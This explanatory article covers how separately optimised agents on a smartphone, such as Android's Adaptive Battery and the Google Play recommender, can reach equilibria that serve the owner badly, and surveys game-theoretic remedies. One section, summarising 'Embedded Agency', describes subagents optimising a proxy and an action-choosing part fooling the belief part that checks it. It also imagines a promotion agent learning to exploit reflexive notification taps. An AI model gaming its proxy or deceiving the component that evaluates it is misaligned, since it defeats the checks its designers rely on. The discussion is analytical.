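# Agents with conflicting goals inside one device: how they interact and how to make them serve the user

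## A phone run by several agents with different goals

A smartphone contains many software components that make small decisions. One sets the processor's speed, another decides which apps may fetch data while the screen is off, and others choose the screen's brightness, the notifications to show and the apps to offer on the store's front page. Engineers usually build each component to improve one narrow measure, such as power saved or apps installed. But the components share one battery, one screen and one owner, so each can do well by its own measure while the phone as a whole serves its owner badly. Game theorists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have worked on versions of this problem, mostly without phones in mind.

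An *agent* here is a part of a product's software that repeatedly chooses actions to improve its own metric. It may be a trained neural network or a set of hand-written rules. A *controller* is an agent whose actions set a machine parameter, such as the processor's speed or the amount of background work an app may do. Android, Google's operating system for phones, has two agents that make a convenient example because Google's AI laboratory DeepMind helped build both.

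### Adaptive Battery

Apps use power to refresh their content in the background before the owner opens them. Much of that power may be unnecessary because nobody uses all their apps equally often, as DeepMind (2018) pointed out when it announced Adaptive Battery. The feature runs a convolutional neural network (a type of model that picks out local patterns in data) on the phone to predict which apps the owner will use in the next few hours and which can wait. Android then allocates background power accordingly. According to *Google Pixel's Hidden Smart Feature Can Save Your Battery Life* (Leroux, 2026), every Google Pixel phone since Android 9 has had the feature.

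The prediction turns into a restriction through "standby buckets", which Ankapura (2018), in *Moar Power in Android 9 Pie and the future*, describes as the part of Android that DeepMind's model powers. Each app sits in one of five buckets, and the bucket determines how long its scheduled jobs may run, how often it may wake the phone with an alarm, and whether it may use the network from the background. Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers, gives these approximate limits:

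| Bucket | Ordinary background jobs | Alarms | Background network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 20 minutes in any hour | No limit | Yes |
| Working set | 10 minutes in any 4 hours | 10 an hour | Yes |
| Frequent | 10 minutes in any 12 hours | 2 an hour | Yes |
| Rare | 10 minutes in any 24 hours | 1 an hour | No |
| Restricted | One session of up to 10 minutes a day | 1 a day | No |

Android lifts the limits while the app is on the screen, and lifts nearly all of them while the phone is charging. On phones without the learned model, Android sorts apps by how recently the owner used them. With the model, Android can put an app that the owner closed a few minutes ago in the "rare" bucket if the model predicts that the owner won't use it for hours.

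Ben Poiesz, the Google product manager in charge of this agent, told VentureBeat in 2018 that the aim was consistency, because owners remember the one day a month when the phone dies early. To pass the narrower engineering test, DeepMind's model had to predict better than a hand-written rule, by enough to make up for the power the model itself used. Google found a little over 5 percent less processor use and 10 percent less background data among users of the test version of Android 9. Those are the company's own figures, from volunteers who may use their phones differently from other people, and they don't show whether anyone missed a message.

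### The recommender in Google Play

Google Play, Android's app store, had more than two billion monthly users in 2019. A Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that the store's newer recommendation system went live that year. DeepMind's *Advanced machine learning helps Play Store users discover personalised apps* (2019) describes three stages of the system.

A *candidate generator* first cuts more than a million apps down to a shortlist. It learns from past installs which apps a person is likely to install next, which biases it towards apps the store shows more often, since they collect more installs for that reason alone. DeepMind corrects for this by giving each app a weight that depends on its installs per showing, relative to the median app in the store. A *reranker* then orders the shortlist. It learns from pairs of apps that a user saw together, treating the one the user installed as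 more relevant. The last stage solves a constrained optimisation problem for every request. It maximises the expected value of a primary metric while requiring secondary metrics to improve by set amounts, though DeepMind did not name the metrics.

So the system learns mainly from installs, which it treats as a sign of what people like. Google also collects more direct evidence. According to its help page on Play search, the search ranking favours apps that people "continue to enjoy after installation". Google also sends out short surveys that ask, among other things, how satisfied people are with an app they recently installed. The store has commercial considerations too. Developers can buy labelled advertising space, and Google tells them that, for some promotional campaigns, the store's staff may weigh how much money an app could make.

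### Where the two meet

Both agents use much the same data. Adaptive Battery needs the owner's pattern of app use, and Play's personalisation can use a log of which apps the owner opened and for how long, according to Google's help page on the subject.

Suppose the store recommends a game and the owner installs it. The recommender's goal is now met, but the game may go on to run jobs, set alarms and send notifications, all of which use power that Adaptive Battery is meant to save. Android limits some of this drain. Android Developers describes a further bucket, with severe restrictions, for apps that the owner has installed and never opened, and since Android 13 most apps fall into the "restricted" bucket after eight days without use. An ignored app therefore probably uses little power. An app that the owner opens now and then, often enough to escape the harshest limits, uses more.

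Adaptive Battery can also affect the store's data. An app in the "rare" bucket has no background network access, so it may show old content when the owner opens it. If the owner then opens it less often, Adaptive Battery has more reason to restrict it, and the store's log looks like that of someone who has lost interest in that sort of app. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists such *hidden feedback loops* among the problems of machine learning systems. The two systems influence each other indirectly, through the world, so neither team finds the link in its own code.

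Apps compete for screen space and the owner's attention through notifications. When the owner taps one, Android temporarily moves the app that sent it into the "active" bucket, so an app whose promotional message gets a tap also gains background time. Google's documentation warns developers not to manipulate the buckets and also suggests that they redesign notifications so that users can interact with them, which moves the app into the active bucket. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but a developer who cares mostly about background time will give more weight to the second.

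The clash between these two systems is an illustration. No known published study measures how Adaptive Battery and Play's recommendations affect each other, and the effect may well be small. Google has since partly linked the two sides through a store rule that counts battery drain against an app. The closest research is on ADAGO, a 2016 recommender that *An App Performance Optimization Advisor for Mobile Device App Marketplaces* (2017) mentions as related work. ADAGO proposes sets of apps with low power and data use and high user ratings, in effect combining both concerns in a single objective from the start.

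### Objectives, side effects and equilibrium

Suppose a phone has n agents, and agent i chooses the action aᵢ. Its *local objective* uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) is the measure that its makers built or trained it to improve. uᵢ depends on every agent's action, but agent i controls only its own. *User value*, U(a₁, …, aₙ), is how good the phone's whole behaviour is for its owner. No log records U directly, and installs, hours of charge and survey answers are stand-ins of varying quality.

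A *side effect* is a harm or benefit that one agent's action causes for the user or another agent, but that the first agent's objective leaves out. Economists call this an externality. The battery charge that the new game uses is a side effect of the recommendation if none of the recommender's metrics includes it.

An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of actions from which no agent i can increase its own uᵢ by changing its action alone. The definition does not involve U, and it does not even guarantee that the agents do well by their own measures. *Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two agents choose numbers w₁ and w₂. The first receives w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₁² and the second receives w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₂², where ε is a small positive number. Both receive zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0. This is an equilibrium because if only one agent moves away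 from zero, the product w₁w₂ stays at zero and the squared term makes that agent's payoff negative. If both moved to 1 together, each would receive 1 − ε/2.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflict

Mobile network engineers run control programs from several vendors on the same equipment, and they sort conflicts between these agents into three kinds. The definitions in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) also apply to phones if one lists the parameters each agent sets and the parameters known to affect each outcome.

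In a *direct conflict*, two agents set the same parameter to different values. Screen brightness is a likely source of such conflicts. Battery Saver, Android's emergency mode for a low battery, used to cut brightness roughly in half, while Adaptive Brightness tries to keep the screen at the level the owner prefers. Google removed the cut in Android 9, the release that introduced Adaptive Brightness. According to Poiesz, Google did this because people pushed the slider back up, sometimes higher than before, so the cut could increase battery use.

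In an *indirect conflict*, two agents set different parameters that affect the same outcome. For example, Adaptive Battery limits an app's background downloads, and the *governor*, which sets the processor's frequency, keeps it low to save power. Both choices lengthen the wait when the owner opens the app. The owner might notice the combined delay but not either delay alone. The agents' settings don't contradict each other, so an engineer has to monitor the outcome to detect the conflict.

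In an *implicit conflict*, one agent's optimisation harms another's outcome through a link nobody had specified. The stale app would be an example if the store's engineers had never listed "background allowance" among the things that affect their usage data. Recommendations would get worse after another team shipped a change to the battery software, and the store's engineers would have no obvious place to look for the cause.

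Wadud and colleagues observe that an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once engineers find the link and add it to the list. They also complain that other papers on radio networks use "implicit" for what the industry's standards body calls "indirect", so readers comparing papers should check how each one defines the terms.

### Why makers divide the work

In principle, a single agent that sets everything to maximise user value could avoid all this. The obstacles are mostly practical. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 18 adjustable settings in *PowerLens*, a research system for managing a phone's power. Those settings allow more than 10¹⁷ combinations, and 13 of the 18 come into play during one session of turn-by-turn navigation. The count excludes notifications and the store.

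The decisions also happen on very different timescales. Processor settings take effect in under ten milliseconds, whereas a standby bucket limits an app's work over hours and a recommendation may take weeks to prove good or bad. A model large enough to judge the recommendation would be far too slow, and use too much power, to set the processor's frequency. Even a small agent like Adaptive Brightness takes only two inputs, the light sensor and the owner's slider, partly because a simpler model uses less power.

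The agents also have different information. A governor reacts to processor load, which can look the same for a video call as for background indexing, though the owner would notice a slowdown only in the call. Feng and colleagues give a similar example for Adaptive Battery, which puts a food-delivery app in the same bucket whether or not the phone's owner is tracking an order at that moment. The store's recommender searches a catalogue of a million apps and doesn't need data on the current load on anyone's processor.

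Separate modules also make the work easier to organise. Different groups can build them with little communication, and a team can replace its own module without changing the rest. Google put the models for Adaptive Battery and Adaptive Brightness into a separate app, Device Health Services, so that it could improve them through the app store without waiting for a new version of Android. But with this independence, one team can at any time change the conditions under which another team's agent learned, without either team noticing.

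### What one maker can change

A phone's maker can often change its agents' goals and read their records, which independent companies in a market cannot do to each other. DeepMind's recommender already maximises one metric subject to constraints on others, and its engineers reported that they could raise the secondary metrics significantly with little loss in the primary one. Adding an app's expected power use as another secondary metric looks like a modest change to such a system, at least in theory. Within the limits of its privacy rules, a maker can also compare two agents' logs and trace a fall in one agent's results to a change in the other.

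A phone can also have an *arbiter*, a component that receives several agents' proposed actions and selects which ones the phone carries out. Android already does part of this. Apps request background jobs, the operating system decides when to run them, and the owner's manual battery setting for an app takes precedence over the bucket Android assigned to it. The research system of Feng and colleagues applies the same principle to all 18 of its settings, and the owner's manual changes again have the highest priority.

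This authority has gaps because many of the phone's parts belong to other companies. The Android and DeepMind teams behind Adaptive Battery worked on different floors of the same London building, but each phone manufacturer may replace Google's bucket algorithm with its own. Feng and colleagues ran their tests on a OnePlus phone with a Qualcomm processor and Google's operating system. The apps come from thousands of developers, who have little reason to save battery for a competitor and whose software decides when to send notifications. More agents are arriving, too. AppFunctions, an early-stage feature introduced in Android Developers Blog (2026), lets assistants such as Google's Gemini find and run functions inside other companies' apps. Google can set the rules for requests between such an assistant and an app, but it cannot change the objective of an app that another company owns.

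## Theory: how agents that each do well can serve the user badly

A phone's agents can reach an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behavior alone, and still serve the owner badly, because the definition of an equilibrium doesn't consider value to the user. A game small enough to solve by hand shows how this happens.

### The battery and promotion game

Suppose a phone has two agents. A promotion agent chooses between Modest promotion (a few suggestions in the app store) and Heavy promotion (the same suggestions plus frequent notifications). A battery controller chooses between Light and Strict limits on background work. Each cell lists hypothetical numbers for the promotion agent's payoff, the battery controller's payoff and user value, in that order.

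| | Light limits | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest promotion** | 3, 3; user value 10 | 0, 4; user value 6 |
| **Heavy promotion** | 5, 0; user value 5 | 1, 1; user value 2 |

If the limits are Light, the promotion agent gets 5 from Heavy and 3 from Modest. If they are Strict, it gets 1 from Heavy and 0 from Modest. Heavy is better either way, so it is the promotion agent's *dominant* action. Strict is dominant for the battery controller, which gets 4 instead of 3 when promotion is Modest and 1 instead of 0 when it is Heavy. So the agents settle on Heavy and Strict, where user value is 2 when 10 was possible.

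Suppose the maker repairs an agent by giving it user value as its objective. If only the promotion agent is repaired, it switches to Modest and the battery controller stays Strict, which raises user value from 2 to 6. If only the battery controller is repaired, it switches to Light and the promotion agent stays Heavy, so user value is 5. User value reaches 10 only when the maker repairs both.

On the company's dashboards, the first team to repair its agent would look worse and the other team would look better. Repairing only promotion cuts its old measure from 1 to 0 and raises the battery controller's from 1 to 4. Repairing only the battery controller cuts its old measure from 1 to 0 and raises promotion's from 1 to 5. A manager who saw only these old measures might undo the repair.

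This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With these numbers, cooperation would also benefit the owner, but if user value at Modest and Light were 1, an agreement between the agents would harm the owner. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) makes a similar point about companies' pricing algorithms, which would in effect collude against customers if they cooperated with each other.

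### A game with no stable outcome

In some games, whatever actions the agents choose, at least one of them could do better by changing its own action. Suppose the promotion agent tries to send one notification a day, at 6 pm or 9 pm, and the battery controller blocks background activity in one of those two hours. The promotion agent gets 1 if the notification goes out and 0 if the controller blocks it. The controller gets 1 for blocking it and 0 otherwise.

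If both agents choose 6 pm, the controller blocks the notification, so the promotion agent gains by moving to 9 pm. The controller's block at 6 pm then catches nothing, so the controller gains by moving to 9 pm too. The promotion agent then returns to 6 pm, the controller follows, and the cycle repeats because one agent always gains by changing its time.

The game has an equilibrium if the agents can choose at random. Let q be the probability that the controller blocks 6 pm. A notification then gets through with probability 1 − q at 6 pm and q at 9 pm. If these differ, the promotion agent should always use the better hour, and the controller should then always block that hour, which restarts the cycle. Only q = 1/2 avoids this. By the same reasoning, the promotion agent must also choose each hour with probability 1/2, and each agent then gets 1/2 on average. Nash proved that every game with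 finitely many agents and actions has at least one such *mixed* equilibrium.

A mixed equilibrium may not suit the owner. If the block also delays messages that the owner is waiting for, it now does so at unpredictable times. Google's product manager wanted Adaptive Battery to behave consistently, and random blocking makes that impossible.

Agents that learn may never reach the half-and-half mix. A learning agent estimates an action's value from past results, which depended on what the other agents were doing at the time. Suppose the controller blocks 6 pm for a month. The promotion agent learns from its log that 9 pm always works, so it moves its notifications there. The controller then learns that blocking 6 pm saves nothing, and switches to blocking 9 pm. The promotion agent's month of data is accurate, but it now leads the agent to choose the wrong hour. If the agent weighted every day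 equally, a longer log would make this worse, because new results would take longer to correct the estimate. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the other agents learn.

Some learning methods still give a guarantee about averages. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. A *no-regret* method brings average regret to zero over time. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains that when all agents use such methods, the record of their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which no agent would have done better on average by committing to one fixed action. Daily behaviour can still keep changing. In the timing game, the promotion agent would get about half its notifications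 through over the year, and an engineer who looked only at yearly averages would see a stable system.

### Nearly shared goals

Agents can serve the user badly even when their goals are almost the same as the user's, not only when their objectives are as far apart as installs and battery life. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, so user value is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is the user value plus a bonus of 4 if its own quality is the lower, 2 if the two are equal, and 0 if its own is the higher.

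If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other is left with 6. The other agent's best reply is to drop to 5, where it gets 5 + 4 = 9 instead of the 8 it would get by matching at 6. The first agent then does best at 4, and the two keep undercutting each other. Even when both are at 1, with 3 each, an agent that drops to 0 gets 4. When both are at 0, each gets 2, and neither can gain by raising its quality, because the service would stay at 0 and the bonus would go to the other agent. This is the game's only equilibrium and the worst outcome for the user. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning methods, including no-regret learning and gradient ascent, would reach it if each agent learned only from its own payoff.

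The bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but a much smaller bonus can have the same effect if the steps in quality are small enough. An agent that drops one step below an equal partner loses one step of quality but gets the full bonus instead of half. The agent therefore gains whenever the bonus is more than twice the step. In his slides for *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer uses qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and a bonus of 22, just over the threshold of 20, and the service again falls to 0. With a bonus of 1 in the original game, two agents at 7 would have no reason to go lower.

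The game also depends on an unusual kind of bonus, one that an agent earns by coming in below the other agent. If each agent instead saved effort by lowering its own quality, and the effort saved by dropping a step was worth less than the user value lost, two agents at 7 would stay there. So the result shows that nearly aligned agents can fail badly, but not that they usually will. A phone maker might create the dangerous version by rewarding whichever of two components used less power that month.

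### Whether agents settle, and how much the user can lose

Certain classes of games rule out some of these problems. A *potential game* has a single function Φ(a₁, …, aₙ) that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. If the agents take turns making changes that benefit them, Φ rises with every change. With finitely many actions, Φ can't rise forever, so the agents eventually stop at an equilibrium. The timing game can't have such a function, because each move in its cycle would raise Φ, but the fourth move would also return Φ to its starting value.

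In a potential game, the agents are guaranteed to settle eventually, but they may settle on a bad outcome. A looser definition requires only that Φ rise whenever the moving agent's payoff rises. The battery and promotion game meets this definition if Φ is the number of agents that have chosen Heavy or Strict. Φ is then 0 at the owner's best outcome and 2 at the worst, and each change an agent makes to raise its own payoff moves the phone towards the worst. A maker can do better by choosing objectives that make user value the potential. Several of the remedies in the next section use this idea.

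The *price of anarchy* measures how bad an equilibrium can be. When the aim is to minimise cost, it is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In a 2016 lecture of the same title, Roughgarden credits the definition to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) and gives an example with two travellers in a small road network. The lowest possible total cost is 24, with one traveller's cost at 14 and the other's at 10. When each picks the best route for itself, both have a cost of 14, so the price of anarchy is 28/24, or about 1.17. When the aim is to maximise a value, the price of anarchy is the value at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value. It is 2/10 in the battery and promotion game and 0 in Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game.

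The concept is most useful when a proof covers a whole class of games at once. In a *congestion game*, agents choose among shared resources, and each resource costs more to use as more agents choose it. Background jobs that slow each other down when they run in the same time slot would be an example. Roughgarden's proof compares an equilibrium s with a best outcome s*. Let Cᵢ be agent i's cost and C the sum over all agents. He calls a game (λ, μ)-*smooth* if, for every pair of outcomes,

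Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side is the sum of the costs each agent would incur by switching to its part of s* while the others stayed at s. At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the left side, and hence at most λC(s*) + μC(s). Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*), provided μ is less than 1. If the cost of each resource increases linearly with the number of users, the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the total cost at any equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the minimum.

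Roughgarden also shows that any bound proved this way holds for the average outcome of no-regret learners, so the agents don't have to reach a Nash equilibrium. That makes the result more relevant to learning software than most equilibrium theory. But C is the sum of the *agents'* costs. The proof carries over to another objective if that objective never exceeds the sum (or, when the aim is to maximise payoffs, never falls below it). No such relation is known between user value on a phone and the sum of installs, hours of charge and processor savings. A maker could prove that its background jobs finish almost as fast as possible overall without learning whether the owner cared about those jobs.

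### Whose decision depends on whose

A payoff table becomes unmanageable with more than a few agents. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, draw the game as a network instead. Rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for things that no agent chooses, and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a rectangle means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. An arrow into an oval or a diamond means that its value depends on whatever the arrow comes from. The two-agent phone might look like this:

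| Node | Shape | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's habits | Oval | None |
| Promotion level | Rectangle | Owner's habits |
| Background limits | Rectangle | Owner's habits |
| App use | Oval | Owner's habits, promotion level, background limits |
| Battery drain | Oval | Owner's habits, promotion level, background limits |
| Promotion payoff | Diamond | App use |
| Battery payoff | Diamond | Battery drain |

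In Koller and Milch's terms, one decision *relies* on another if an agent needs to know the rule behind the other decision to choose its own best rule. They give a test that uses only the arrows. To check whether the promotion decision relies on the background limits, the test adds a hidden variable that alters the battery controller's rule, then holds fixed the promotion agent's choice and everything it knows. The promotion decision relies on the limits if the variable could still affect the inputs to the promotion payoff. Here it could, because the limits affect app use. The same test shows that the battery controller's decision relies on promotion, so the dependence is circular and an engineer has to solve for both rules together.

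A small change to the diagram can break the circle. Suppose the maker scores promotion on installs alone, and background limits have no effect on installs. Promotion then no longer relies on the battery controller, though the battery controller still relies on promotion, so an engineer can work out the promotion rule first and the battery rule afterwards. Google's recommender, which learns mainly from installs, is probably closer to this version. This version is easier to predict but no better for the owner, because nothing that happens after the install affects the promotion agent's score.

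Suppose the battery controller can see how heavily the store is promoting an app. In the simple diagram, the controller then no longer needs to know the store's promotion rule. But if the store also has private evidence of how much the owner will like the app, a promotion carries information that would help predict battery drain. The controller can interpret that information only if it has a model of when the store promotes apps. Koller and Milch illustrate the same point with a card game, in which a player who sees an opponent's bet must know the opponent's betting habits to judge the hidden card.

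The arrows show where one agent's best choice might depend on another's, but with the actual payoffs it may not. In the battery and promotion game, each agent's choice affects the other's payoff, but Heavy and Strict are dominant, so each agent's best choice is the same whatever the other does. The timing game has the same pattern of arrows, but each agent's best choice depends entirely on the other's. An engineer can use the diagram to decide which pairs of agents to investigate, but needs measurements to find out which of those pairs matter.

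The method also saves a lot of computation when most agents affect only their neighbours. Koller and Milch tested it on a game in which landowners along a road choose what to build, and each cares only about the adjacent plots and the one opposite. They solved a version with 34 landowners in about an hour and 21 minutes, although the full game tree would have had 3⁶⁸ endpoints. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory and comes with open-source software that computes equilibria from such diagrams.

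### Controllers with wrong models of each other

An agent that relies on another's decision can be wrong about how the other decides, and then even crude rules can interact badly. Conitzer describes an example from Amazon in a 2023 talk also called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. One bookseller's software set its price slightly below a competitor's, while the competitor's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and a book about the genetics of flies reached $24 million before someone stopped the increases.

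More sophisticated controllers can have the same problem. Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson (2026), in *Stability Despite Misalignment*, study controllers that plan by solving a game. At every step, each controller computes an equilibrium to predict what all the controllers will do over the next few steps. It carries out only the first action of its own plan, then observes the system and plans again. To compute the equilibrium, each controller needs a model of the others' objectives.

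In the main example, two controllers share a quantity x that both should keep near zero. One could think of x as how far a phone's temperature is above its target. Left alone, x shrinks to 0.8 times its size at each step. Each controller knows its own objective but has a wrong model of the other's. If both use controller 1's model of the game, x shrinks to 0.712 times its size at each step, and if both use controller 2's model, it shrinks to 0.730 times its size. But if each uses its own model, x grows to 1.278 times its size at each step.

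x grows because each controller leaves the correction to the other. With the published factors, controller 1 pushes x outward by 0.212 times its current size because its model predicts that controller 2 will pull it back by 0.300 times. Controller 2 pushes outward by 0.266 times and predicts that controller 1 will pull back by 0.336 times. As a result, x becomes 0.8 + 0.212 + 0.266 = 1.278 times as large, although both controllers forecast at every step that it is about to shrink. From a starting value of 1, x stops growing only at about 309, where the predicted actions have reached their allowed limits.

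Yıldırım and colleagues test how wrong firms' models of each other can be before a market becomes unstable. In a simulated market with two firms, they vary the error in each firm's model of its rival from 0 (correct) to 1 (badly wrong). The market stays stable around its normal price up to an error of about 0.84. They also derive a mathematical test that can certify in advance that a system will settle, but the test is cautious and certifies this market only up to an error of about 0.48.

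So moderate errors may be harmless, and a shared wrong model can be safer than two different ones. These results come from simulations of simple linear systems, in which each controller has an exact model of how its actions affect the system and is wrong only about the other's objectives. As far as published work shows, Adaptive Battery and the store's recommender don't solve games against each other. Agents that manage heat or processor speed are closer to the example because they act on one physical quantity many times a second, and researchers have measured a spiral between processor governors on real hardware.

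### Better parts, worse whole

A maker can also have problems with agents that have no conflicting goals and don't react to each other. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which one model's output is another model's input. It defines a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that makes an earlier model more accurate on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model on the new input.

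Wu and colleagues tested a system that a self-driving car might have. One model estimates how far away things are from a pair of camera images, and two others use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. When the researchers changed how they trained the distance model, its average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, but both car detectors they tried became less accurate. On a standard accuracy score, one fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and the other from 33.6 to 32.8. For pedestrians, one detector fell from 34.4 to 27.6 on the same score. The other stayed about the same, but it dropped by two points when the researchers scored it on positions seen from above.

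The likely causes differ. The new distance model was better at close range and worse at long range, and most cars were far away, so the car detector benefited little from the improvement. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better, so the pedestrian detector should have improved. But its training data included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have made it worse at detecting nearby ones. When the researchers removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new distance model helped both detectors.

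Wu and colleagues also describe how improving one model can harm a later model that combines its output with another's. If the two earlier models make opposite mistakes, the later model can learn to cancel them out, so correcting only one leaves the other's mistakes uncancelled. If an improved model's output becomes more like the other's, the later model has less independent information to use. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen in advertising, where one model predicts clicks and another predicts purchases, since people can only buy after they click.

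The same thing could happen to a phone. Suppose a new version of Adaptive Battery's predictor gets better at predicting games, which the owner opens every day, but slightly worse at predicting a parking app the owner opens twice a month. Its overall accuracy rises, but the owner has to wait in a car park for the parking app to update. The conflict games wouldn't reveal this problem, because there is only one agent and its objective is reasonable. The error is in how the objective weights different cases. The drops in Wu and colleagues' experiment were mostly small, though, and they note that better early models often do improve later ones, so it still makes sense to improve the parts and test the whole system after each change.

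### Conflict inside a single agent

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that building one agent with one goal may only move the problem of conflicting goals inside that agent. The paper informally surveys difficulties in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. One of these is *subsystem alignment*, or keeping an agent's own parts from working against each other.

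They give three reasons why a unified agent might contain parts with other goals. First, the agent has to split a large task into *subgoals*, and a part that pursues only a subgoal can damage the whole. For example, an agent that builds houses shouldn't create a helper that cares only about stairs. Second, a part is useful because it handles something smaller than the whole problem, so it can't hold the whole goal and needs some kind of *pointer* back to it. The agent then judges the part by a proxy, and a part that optimises hard may learn to satisfy the proxy instead of doing the job. The third reason is *search*. When engineers train a system by trying many candidates and keeping the one that scores best, the winner may itself pursue a goal, and that goal may match the score only on the cases they tried.

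Demski and Garrabrant also warn against designs that work only while the parts are about equally capable. They imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that chooses actions and uses those beliefs to check how well it is doing. If the part that chooses actions becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the other part than to improve the world. They admit this design is "not particularly realistic".

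A milder version of this could happen on a phone. When Android relaxes an app's background limits after the owner taps its notification, it treats the tap as a sign of the owner's interest. A promotion agent that learned by trial and error which notifications lead to the most later activity could come to favour ones that people tap by reflex, even if no engineer planned it. The more capable that agent became relative to a fixed battery rule, the less reliable taps would be as a sign of what the owner wants.

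The argument is weakest for today's phones. Demski and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with powerful systems that find other optimisers through search, and they offer no experiment. They also concede that the problem may be fairly easy when people design every part explicitly, as engineers do with a governor or a set of standby buckets. The argument applies more to learned agents, and more still to assistants that split a request into smaller tasks and hand them to other software.

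### What the models assume

All of these models start from a fixed list of agents. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that designers choose where one agent ends and another begins. A fleet of self-driving cars that share data and software updates could count as many agents or as one. It is just as hard to say where Adaptive Battery begins and ends, because Google's model makes the prediction, Android applies the limits, and a phone manufacturer may have replaced the rule that connects the two. The choice affects what the models predict. If an engineer treats the two agents in the battery and promotion game as one agent that maximises the sum of their payoffs, the predicted outcome becomes Modest and Light.

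The payoffs are a bigger problem. Finding a dominant action only requires knowing which of two results ranks higher under an agent's objective, and the agent's code may show that. The price of anarchy is a ratio, so it also requires user value to have a true zero, which a satisfaction survey doesn't supply. Adding 100 to every user value in the battery and promotion game keeps the outcomes in the same order and the same distance apart, but it changes the ratio from 2/10 to 102/110, which makes the equilibrium look nearly perfect.

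Many phone agents don't optimise in the way equilibrium theory requires. For example, a hand-written standby rule applies the same limits whether promotion is Modest or Heavy. The phone may still end up at an equilibrium, because engineers keep adjusting the rules to improve their team's metric, but each move then takes a software release. Unlike the agents in these games, the engineers can also read complaints and talk to the other team.

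In the simple games, both agents also choose only once and at the same time. If the promotion agent had to fix its notification hour for a week and the battery controller could adjust every day, the controller would block nearly everything after the first day. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that agents that play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing defection, provided they give enough weight to later rounds. This works only if each agent can observe what the other did and respond to it. The store's recommender may have data showing that people have stopped opening a certain app, but not that the battery controller was the cause.

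## Theory: ways to make separate agents serve the user

In the battery and promotion game, the owner gets a user value of 2 when 10 was possible. The phone's maker could put one controller in charge of both decisions, or keep the two agents and change their rewards or the rules they act under. Nearly every remedy can reach 10 in a game this small, so it is more useful to compare what the maker has to know beforehand and what happens if that knowledge is slightly wrong.

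### One controller with a weighted sum

A central controller would set promotion and background limits together. Suppose it maximises

w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂,

where u₁ is the promotion payoff, u₂ is the battery payoff and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Modest and Light scores 3 for any w, because both payoffs are 3, and Heavy and Strict always scores 1. Modest and Strict scores 4(1 − w), so it wins when w is below 0.25, and user value is then 6. Heavy and Light scores 5w, so it wins when w is above 0.6, with a user value of 5. Only between 0.25 and 0.6 does the controller pick Modest and Light.

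Even a badly weighted controller does better here than two separate agents, because no weight makes it choose Heavy and Strict, which is worse on both measures than Modest and Light. But centralising does not correct wrong weights. If a company sets w at 0.7, a controller working as designed will promote heavily every day.

The effect of a weight of 0.5 depends on the units of the payoffs, so it isn't necessarily neutral. If the battery team multiplied its payoffs by 10, say by reporting a finer unit of charge, the range of weights that gives Modest and Light would move to between about 0.77 and 0.94, and a weight of 0.5 would produce Modest and Strict. To choose w sensibly, someone must decide how many installs an hour of charge is worth.

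A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no change to it would benefit one party without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when an agent acts for several parties who share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. People often cite this theorem in favour of weighted sums, but Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that the result does not hold when the parties' beliefs differ.

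In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake cannot give both of them 27. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs and shift its weights over time towards whoever predicted its observations better.

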